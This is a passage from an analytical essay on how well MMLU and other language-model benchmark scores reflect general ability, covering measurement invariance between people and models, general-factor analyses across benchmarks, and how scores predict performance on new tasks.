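For 83.5% of the models, STEM and non-STEM abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Some of the exceptions are clearly stronger in STEM than their totals suggest. Paquin and Jain describe these as models tuned for reasoning and give Qwen2-72B as an example, with a gap of 0.88 standard deviations. The total is a poor guide to how well such a model would handle a technical task, because more than three-quarters of the questions are not about STEM.

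This group may matter more now than its size in the study suggests. The 1,000 models are mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the leaderboard scored them by the probabilities they gave to the answers, without letting them reason in writing. Training a model to reason at length improves mathematics far more than most other subjects, so it could widen the gap between the two abilities. Paquin and Jain leave open whether their results extend to the leading commercial models. Those models also score so close to MMLU's ceiling that the test could hardly show that gap.

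Paquin and Jain recommend that benchmarks report separate scores for retrieval and reasoning, calculated from the text of the questions. But the text features explain less than 4% of difficulty, which makes them a weak basis for separate scores. Reporting STEM and non-STEM accuracy separately is simpler and would still identify the models that the total score describes badly.

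## Whether an exam written for people measures the same thing in a model

When a doctor passes the written part of a medical licensing exam, a hospital can infer that the doctor also has skills the exam doesn't test. Someone who knows that much medicine has usually spent years on the wards too, learning how to talk to a frightened patient and when to call for help. A language model gets its medical knowledge from text, without the years on the wards, so the same score may imply much less about what else it can do.

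### What passing an exam implies

For people, the inference depends on a correlation between the exam score and the untested skill. If we express both as standard deviations from the group's average, the best straight-line prediction of the skill is

$$\hat{z}_{\text{skill}} = r \, z_{\text{exam}}$$

where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = 0.5, we should expect a doctor who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam to be one standard deviation above average at, say, calming patients. With *r* = 0, we should expect average skill whatever the score. A value of *r* found among doctors applies only to doctors. To find it for models, researchers have to test many models on both the exam and the other skill, and a higher exam score is no substitute.

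Sühr and colleagues argue that testing models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Anyone who has learned enough law to pass the bar exam has normally also learned that a cited case has to exist, so examiners don't need to test for it. In a model, the two can come apart. (The lawyers had presumably passed the exam themselves, and they didn't check the citations.)

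In VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that bar exams overemphasize subject knowledge and underemphasize practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. The exams have this weakness for human candidates too, but their training usually makes up for it. In the same article, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell warns that models make errors that are hard to predict and unlike human ones, so we shouldn't assume that models generalize as people do. Mitchell leaves open whether such models could ever reason like humans, because researchers know too little about how the models work.

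### Whether the same skills go together in models

School mathematics is a good subject for checking this because people learn it in a known order. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared eight models with 18,066 students on 4,118 questions. It used New York State's curriculum standards to identify which questions are prerequisites for others, as addition is for multiplication. A learner who solves a question by understanding it should also be able to solve its prerequisites.

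| | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Accuracy on prerequisites of solved questions (%) | Solved questions with every prerequisite also solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5 | 93.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0 | 86.2 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 63.8 | 12.7 |

The last column, which Cui and colleagues emphasize, probably exaggerates the difference. A question has 16 prerequisites on average. The models answered all the questions, while each student attempted only some, so the students had fewer chances to make a mistake.

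The first two columns are more informative. When students solve a question, their accuracy on its prerequisites is 14 points higher than their overall accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference is one point. Qwen3-80B had less room to improve, but it closed only a fifth of the gap to 100%, while the students closed two-thirds. Some of the students' 14 points may arise because earlier material is usually easier for people and because students who solve advanced questions tend to be stronger overall. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the questions by topic, and only 79% of the labels in a checked sample were right, but the gap in the last column was about the same size on the correctly labelled questions. Solving an advanced problem therefore seems to be weaker evidence of a grasp of the basics for a model than for a student.

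Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, collected the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into human categories, such as understanding, summarization and exams. They then regrouped the benchmarks by how similarly these ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the human categories also apply to models, the two groupings should match.

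The correlations between models' benchmark scores partly matched the relationships between abilities in people. Among 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, MMLU grouped with five other exam benchmarks, and five of the six correlated with each other above 0.7. Two mathematics benchmarks correlated at 0.86. But benchmarks for understanding, analysing and summarizing a text, which Zan and colleagues consider closely related skills in people, formed separate groups. The three summarization benchmarks didn't even group with each other, and two commonsense benchmarks, SIQA and PIQA, had a correlation of at most 0.2. The groups also changed for models with 10 to 20 billion parameters.

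Zan and colleagues had no human scores on the same benchmarks to compare, which weakens this as evidence that models differ from people. Two of the summarization benchmarks use Chinese texts and the third uses English, so the languages in a model's training data could explain why they separate. Leaving out large models also lowers correlations, since size tends to raise all the scores together. Still, the results better support using MMLU to predict how a model will do on other exams than using it to predict how well the model will summarize a document.

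### Measurement invariance

Comparing the scores of two groups also requires the questions to work in the same way in both. Specialists in testing call this condition *measurement invariance*. For a question with a right answer, it means that at equal ability, the chance of a correct answer does not depend on the group:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta)$$

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, as in item response theory, and *g* is the group, such as people or models. One group may still score higher than the other, as long as the whole difference comes from ability.

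Suppose a student and a model know the same amount of chemistry and take a 20-question test. On each of 16 questions, both have a 75% chance of answering correctly. The other four depend on a diagram that leaves out the water molecules, as textbook diagrams often do. The student is used to this and still has a 75% chance on each, but the model's chance falls to 25%. The student can expect 15 correct answers and the model 13. Anyone comparing the totals would conclude that the student knows more chemistry, but the difference comes entirely from a drawing convention.

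Nobody can observe *θ* directly, so researchers compare test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, did this with two exams. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both exams 20 times. For each question, the researchers fitted the equation

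$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R G$$

where *P* is the chance of a right answer, *R* is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and *G* is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If the question is invariant, *β*<sub>2</sub> and *β*<sub>3</sub> are zero. If *β*<sub>2</sub> is not zero, the question favours one group, and *β*<sub>3</sub> allows the advantage to vary with ability.

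The method flagged ten questions on each exam. By the average of the chemistry questions, the two groups looked similar, with 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but some of the flagged questions had enormous gaps:

| What the chemistry question requires | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking mass across a whole experiment, not just the metal | 48.4 | 97.9 |
| Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 42.9 | 91.7 |
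| Interpreting a simplified picture of particles in a solution | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Seeing why it matters that gas volumes were measured "under the same conditions" | 78.3 | 36.5 |

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The equation then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and very little on the chemistry test, though one of the ten chemistry questions it had flagged earlier proved unreliable. A second statistical method gave the opposite result for which group each of the 20 flagged questions favoured. That looks like a labelling error, because the raw chemistry scores fit the equation's results.

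The exact number of flagged questions also deserves little weight, because twenty runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to twenty independent students. MMLU has no pictures, which were one of the main causes of the differences, but another cause does apply to it, namely wrong options based on common mistakes, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots didn't make that mistake. A question that is hard for people mainly because of a common mistake can be easy for a model that doesn't make it, and then a right answer is less impressive from the model than from a student.

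Wording can also make a question harder for a model than for people. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a study of chatbots on a physics test, 87% of students answered one question correctly, while GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of its attempts. The researchers blamed the word "comoving" and replaced it with "attached" before comparing the results. They hadn't matched students and models by ability, so this isn't a strict test of invariance, but a question about motion shouldn't depend so heavily on one word.

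Other studies compare which questions are hard for people and for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* tested 18 models on reading, US history and economics. The models' responses correlated most strongly with people's in reading, but the correlations weren't very strong overall. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models in place of students when trying out new exams. The order of difficulty for models can largely match the order for students, though how closely varies widely between subjects and tests. On a national exam in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. This partial match isn't enough to treat equal scores as equal ability. MMLU's human figures can't be used for this kind of comparison because they are totals and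 estimates, with no answers to individual questions.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it had died. They call it an "ontological error" to treat the model's score as a measurement of a human trait, because the model may not have that trait.

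They argue that test-makers choose questions and interpret scores according to how a particular group of people answers, which is why nobody would give young children the SAT, a college admission test for American teenagers. They also argue that the theory behind a test may not apply to models. Psychologists describe personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ from each other in quite different ways. Anyone who wants to use the test on models has to check again that it suits the population and that its theory applies, and has to establish measurement invariance at a minimum.

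A model and a person can get similar scores for trivial reasons, so similar scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in both. Personality questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 for the first statement and a 2 for the second, an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like an ordinary person. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to make predictions that would probably fail if the model did not have the trait. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to human tests of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* Sühr and colleagues report that the scores were not a valid guide to how models behaved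 on related tasks.

This argument is stronger for personality than for MMLU. A robot has no pulse, but a model that names the right artery has answered correctly in the same sense as a student who does so. It is doubtful, though, that the answer indicates everything about the model that it would normally indicate about the student. So the argument counts much more against calling a score "expert-level intelligence" than against treating it as a record of which questions the model can answer.

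### Claims that AI beats humans

In 2024, *Nature* reported that AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people at tasks including reading comprehension and competition mathematics, based on benchmark results in Stanford's AI Index for that year. In a post titled *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, Mitchell objected that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself. Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a benchmark's creators hope it tests.

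Better tests could in principle remove three of the problems Mitchell cites: contamination, practice on similar questions, and shortcuts. In one example of a shortcut, a system that identified skin cancers in photographs relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

Mitchell also warns that a model's test performance may not correlate with its real-world performance the way a person's does. This objection would hold even for a flawless test, because it concerns what the test leaves out. It applies to Google's claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts on MMLU, whether or not the estimate of human performance is accurate. Models may still beat people at reading or mathematics, but establishing that requires comparing them on the work itself.

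### Comparing models with each other

The best reply to these objections is that many users of MMLU don't need a comparison with people. A test can help a company choose the better of two models even if a score of 80% means something quite different for a student. Sühr and colleagues accept that a leaderboard based on MMLU is useful for comparing models and encouraging competition, as long as nobody mistakes the ranking for a measurement of intelligence. The grouping of exam benchmarks in Zan and colleagues' study supports the reply, since a model that ranked high on one exam usually ranked high on the others. So does Paquin and Jain's audit, in which a single ability score summarized most of the 1,000 open models.

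But invariance can also fail between models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to claim that extra training on legal questions would raise a model's general intelligence along with its MMLU score.

Two models can also reach the same score by answering different questions correctly. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost equal accuracy on Cui and colleagues' mathematics questions. The overlap reported for the pair implies that GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91% of the questions that Claude solved, compared with the 85% expected by chance, and more than half of those that Claude missed. The open models overlapped more, possibly because they share training data. Groups of weaker and stronger students overlapped almost completely, but this overstates the overlap between individual students. Cui and colleagues counted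 a question as known to a group if more than half of its members got it right, which smooths out individual differences.

It is also unclear which models a correlation should describe. Hugging Face's leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them closely related, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample would be. They also don't think it is settled whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population. Zeinfeld and colleagues, for instance, treated each run of a chatbot as a separate student.

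## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that beats another on MMLU usually beats it at programming, competition mathematics and science questions too. This is the strongest evidence for the transfer assumption. If scores on very different tests rise together, a score on one test helps predict scores on the others, even if that test's answer key has errors and some of its questions reward exam technique. But how well it predicts performance on new tasks depends on why the scores rise together, and several explanations fit the data.

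Psychologists have argued over a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, caused it. The statistical counterpart is a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

### How researchers find a general factor

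The simplest method is principal component analysis. Suppose 20 models have taken five benchmarks. Researchers first express every score in standard deviations above or below its benchmark's average, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 5. They then find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how well a single number summarizes all five scores.

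If *K* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the best weights are equal and the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.875, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5, or 90%, of the variance in their standardized scores. If the five are uncorrelated, it explains only one benchmark's share, or 20%. The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. With a weak correlation of 0.3, it is 65% for two benchmarks and 37% for ten, so percentages from studies that use different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

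Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It assumes that each test also has some variance of its own, for example from an odd answer format, and uses hidden factors to explain the variance that the tests share. A test's *loading* on a factor is, in the simplest case, its correlation with that factor. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size.

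### From three factors to one

Early results suggested that several abilities underlie benchmark scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of ordinary text). Together these explained 82% of the variance. MMLU loaded on two of them, at 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension.

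The correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a model that was strong in one respect tended to be strong in the others. But models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that training can improve one ability while harming another. The study had barely more models than tasks, though, and its three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

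With a much larger sample of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores on 12 tests. They had started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. They had expected four further factors like those that psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading with factual knowledge.

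Nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, so this result is partly about MMLU itself. The other three were GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and WinoGrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to). Their correlations with the nine MMLU tests average 0.71, almost as high as the average for all 12, so the general factor doesn't come only from correlations among the MMLU tests.

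These correlations are stronger than those in people, whose scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores contain less random error. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, with nothing on spatial reasoning.

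More recent analyses use harder and more varied benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and several programming tests. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on this factor, and MMLU-Pro's was the eighth highest at 0.825.

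If one factor accounts for all the variance two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on that factor. For MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, that product is 0.825 × 0.834, or about 0.69. This is a high correlation for two tests that look so different, and defenders of the transfer assumption would hope for such a result.

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and the first component explained 90% of the variance among those 19. MMLU had the highest weight, 0.46, but the lowest was 0.44. The component is therefore nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, and each of the other four represents it about as well as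 MMLU does.

The figure is lower when the tests are more varied. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organization Epoch AI analysed the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, including tests of watching videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. The first component explained about half the variance. With dozens of benchmarks, the formula above gives a share close to the average correlation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 here, similar to the figure for people. This number is approximate because many models had not taken every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

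### Whether the general factor has weakened

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a decline. When Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks (leaving out GPQA Diamond), the first component's share rose and then fell:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92 |
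| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64 |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which were especially good at mathematics. Krakauer suggests that these models introduced a second dimension, which separates depth of search from breadth of recall. If so, MMLU measures only one of two abilities.

However, the last group has only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, which is too few for a statistical test. Large correlations easily arise by chance in a group this small. Even if the four scores were random and unrelated, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average. The 64% figure is therefore compatible with no decline, a sharp decline or almost anything in between.

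There is better evidence for a smaller fall. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. Reasoning models can't have caused this fall, because they came later. Krakauer attributes it to developers taking different paths, with some fine-tuning for programming and others changing the models' internal design. But seven models per group is very few, and Krakauer compared each group with random data, not with the other group. Some scores were also nearing their ceilings, which narrows their range and by itself lowers correlations.

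The general factor may be weaker than it was in 2023, but newer data show that it has survived the arrival of reasoning models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses leading models from this year and finds that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance across a dozen benchmarks. Parallel analysis again supported a single factor. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found also comes from benchmarks on which reasoning models excel.

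Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks' scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. This could simply result from the subtraction. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(*K* − 1) for *K* benchmarks, or −0.25 for five, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off, in which models gain knowledge at the expense of programming.

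MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, but MMLU had little or no positive correlation with any of these four. An MMLU score therefore seems to predict results on these benchmarks only through the general factor.

This supports the transfer assumption but raises a problem for the measurement assumption. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as well with history trivia as with other mathematics tests, researchers have no evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular. Likewise, the more closely MMLU scores correlate with scores on tests of other abilities, the weaker the case that MMLU measures academic knowledge specifically. But Krakauer's five benchmarks included no second broad test of knowledge, so the analysis couldn't have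 found a specific link between MMLU and other knowledge tests even if one exists.

### What the factor could be

A general factor summarizes correlations without revealing their cause. Krakauer borrows a distinction from psychology between *g* as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, and *g* as a real capacity that makes people good at many things. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the regularity could arise without the capacity. If every test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, their scores will correlate. MMLU and a programming test, for example, both require careful reading and some arithmetic.

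*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes two theories of what it takes to measure an ability. In the representational theory, the questions should be a fair sample of all the situations in which the ability matters. Benchmark developers seem to follow this theory when they collect thousands of questions. But an ability like reasoning matters in infinitely many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions represents it. In the causal theory, which most psychologists now prefer, the ability has to cause the answers. A general factor is evidence that scores have some common cause, but that cause might not be an ability.

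The simplest one-factor model shows why the correlations can't settle this. If all scores are in standard deviations from the average, then model *i*'s score on test *j* is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + e_{ij}$$

where *F<sub>i</sub>* is the model's value on the common factor, *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the test's loading, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever is specific to that model and test. The correlation between tests *j* and *k* is then *λ<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>k</sub>*. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81 whether *F* is a reasoning ability, the logarithm of the model's size, its release date or the developer's budget. To choose between these explanations, researchers need information from outside the table of scores.

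### Size and release date

Model size could explain why scores rise together, since larger models do better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters. Most of the gain came below about ten billion parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size.

Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores. The dominant factor then split into two main ones, which accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that the single factor had been an illusion.

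Kearns's own figures support a weaker conclusion. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so more than half was due to something else. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor also split into almost the same pieces even when the analysis left size out. That analysis differed from the ordinary one only in converting the scores to a scale that allows for S-shaped growth, so the conversion seems to have split the factor, rather than the information about size.

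The most useful part of Kearns's study is a prediction test. Kearns withheld one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The relation between those capabilities and the withheld task came from the 80% of models that did worst on it, and Kearns used it to predict the scores of the best 20%. Principal components and size alone went through the same test:

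| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Capabilities estimated with Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Principal components of the other 18 tasks | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between the first two methods could easily be chance, and about 70% of it came from a single task about the timing of events. But predicting from size alone was the least accurate of the three methods on all 19 tasks. Knowing a model's other scores made the predictions far more accurate than knowing its size alone. Those scores would have added little if they rose together only because some models are larger.

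This is direct evidence of transfer, but only between similar tasks. All 19 tasks come from one collection and use multiple-choice questions, so skill at the format could carry over along with any deeper ability. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, so the test doesn't rule out pretraining computation as the common cause.

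Scores may also rise together because newer models are better at everything. Developers keep finding better methods and buying more computing power, so a table that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 would show strong correlations even if the skills were unrelated. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark.

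Krakauer subtracted this trend, leaving how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. The five benchmarks still all correlated positively, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. MMLU's correlations with the other four were between 0.76 and 0.79. A model that is unusually good at MMLU for its age is therefore usually also good at programming and mathematics for its age, and general progress over time can't explain that.

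Model size might explain some of the correlation separately from release date, because companies often release a large and a small model on the same day. Kearns controlled for size and Krakauer for date, but neither controlled for both. Each factor accounts for part of the correlation, and together they would presumably account for more.

### Shared training data

The correlations may also arise because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, a possibility Krakauer mentions. This text covers law, medicine, mathematics and programming. A model that learns from more of it, or from a better selection of it, could improve in every subject without having any ability that connects them, much as someone who reads more of an encyclopedia learns more about both chemistry and history.

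This explanation is hard to test without access to the training data. Burnell and colleagues found no clear relation between their three factors and the amount of text a model had trained on, but most of the models for which they knew this amount had trained on similar amounts.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

The remaining explanation is that developers deliberately work on every skill at once. Epoch AI contrasts two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise this ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

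A school report can be ambiguous in the same way. One pupil gets high marks in every subject because she learns quickly, and another because her parents have hired a tutor for each one. Their marks may be identical until the school adds a subject that nobody has a tutor for.

Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, was better than any human at go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialized systems at one language task after another.

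Epoch AI's evidence is the second component in its data, which captures the largest difference between models that the general factor misses. This component gives positive weights to tests of agents, in which a model carries out office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

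Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agents, and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, that focus should have raised the mathematics scores too. Epoch AI considers this a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. That assessment seems right, because the second component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis and much smaller than the first. Some specialization is also compatible with a strong common ability, just as a good all-round athlete may still be a better runner than swimmer.

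Developers' spending is potentially stronger evidence. They invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved everything. Epoch AI points out that this isn't decisive either, since training on specialized tasks might also improve performance on other tasks.

In the equal-practice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the rankings on different benchmarks agreed more after all models received the same preparation. If the rankings had agreed mainly because developers prepared their models for each benchmark, equal preparation should have reduced the agreement. Differences in preparation for particular tests therefore seem to hide a common factor more than they create one. But the experiment equalized only a short period of practice before each test, so it couldn't cancel out years of work by developers on mathematics, programming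 and other subjects.

### Predictions for a new task

These explanations differ most in their predictions for a new task that no developer has trained models to do. In the one-factor model, the prediction depends on whether the new task loads highly on the factor, which the correlations among existing benchmarks don't determine.

| Cause of the general factor | Expected result on a new, untargeted task |
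|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Models with high benchmark scores do better, even if the task looks unfamiliar |
| Model size | Larger models do better, but among models of the same size benchmark scores add little |
| Release date | Newer models do better, but among models of the same age benchmark scores add little |
| Shared training data | High scorers do better if the internet has plenty of text about similar tasks |
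| Work on every skill at once | High scorers have no advantage, unless the task needs a skill that developers have already trained |

Suppose two models have the same size and release date, but one scores 85% on MMLU and the other scores 70%. A company wants one of them to sort through the rules of an obscure board game that has never appeared online. If a single ability explains the scores, the company should choose the first model with some confidence. If the first model's developer simply did more work on academic subjects, the MMLU scores are no reason to prefer it. Both causes can also contribute, in which case the first model would have an advantage, but a smaller one than the correlations between benchmarks suggest.

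Epoch AI proposes testing this by checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the published examples would probably make transfer look weaker than it is.

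Haznitrama and colleagues built tests that come fairly close to this proposal by adapting three that psychologists use on people. In these tests, the model has to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, search boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box twice, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.97, but even 0.5 would mean a fair amount of transfer to tasks quite unlike exam questions.

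Models' benchmark scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their results on abstract patterns shown as pictures instead of text, an exception to the average pattern. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of these puzzles and GPT-5 only 28%, while people typically solve about 81%. Because the sample is small, this correlation is even less certain than the other one and could plausibly be as high as 0.7. Still, 10 of the 11 standard benchmarks use only text, as MMLU does, so they may be weak evidence of a model's ability to interpret pictures.

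Creativity may be another partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models in six areas of creativity and finds that a single factor explains 81.5% of the variance. The factor still explains 76.8% after the researchers control for general capability, so creative tasks seem to share something that standard benchmarks largely miss. MMLU scores may therefore be a poor guide to which model writes more original stories.

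## How well the score predicts performance on other tests and on paid work

Researchers can measure how well one benchmark predicts another by using some models to fit the relation between the two scores, then predicting the scores of other models. There is plenty of evidence for exams that resemble each other, less for tasks such as following instructions or working as an agent, and least for paid work, where researchers can do little more than compare benchmark scores with scores on the work.

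### Similar exams

Item response theory offers a way to carry a result from one exam to another. Suppose researchers have estimated a model's ability *θ* from exam A. If they also know how difficult and how discriminating each question in exam B is, they can predict the model's score on B by averaging its chances on the individual questions:

$$\text{predicted score on B} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_j(\theta - b_j))}$$

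Here *N* is the number of questions in B. Their discriminations *a<sub>j</sub>* and difficulties *b<sub>j</sub>* come from other models' answers, so the model itself doesn't have to take exam B.

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ability estimated from one benchmark predicts scores on another. They used 6,612 checkpoints, snapshots of models saved during training. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Each checkpoint was scored on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Ability estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, closely predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge, and the abilities estimated from the two sets correlated at 0.99. Most other pairs of benchmarks also correlated strongly, with the exception of BoolQ, whose questions have only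 two possible answers.

The 0.99 figure comes from unusually favourable conditions. ARC's creators designed the two sets as easier and harder versions of the same test. The checkpoints also range from tiny, barely trained models to finished ones with 250 times as many parameters, and differences that large show up on almost any test. When Truong and colleagues compared 12 much stronger models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.80, even though the exams share a format and a purpose. They advise checking the correlation between two benchmarks before relying on such a forecast, unless the tests were clearly built to measure the same thing.

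In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five benchmarks, though not MMLU: MATH, GPQA, the puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (mysteries and similar stories that take several steps of inference) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). From the answers of 3,048 models, they learned how 100 separate skills relate to the questions. They then predicted the scores of 200 new models on questions they had set aside. Assuming that every new model was average gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Using 100 randomly chosen answers from each new model reduced the error to 6.1 points, and using all 7,618 available answers reduced it to 4.2. Some of that remaining error is due to chance, because two of the benchmarks had fewer than 140 questions set aside.

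### Following instructions

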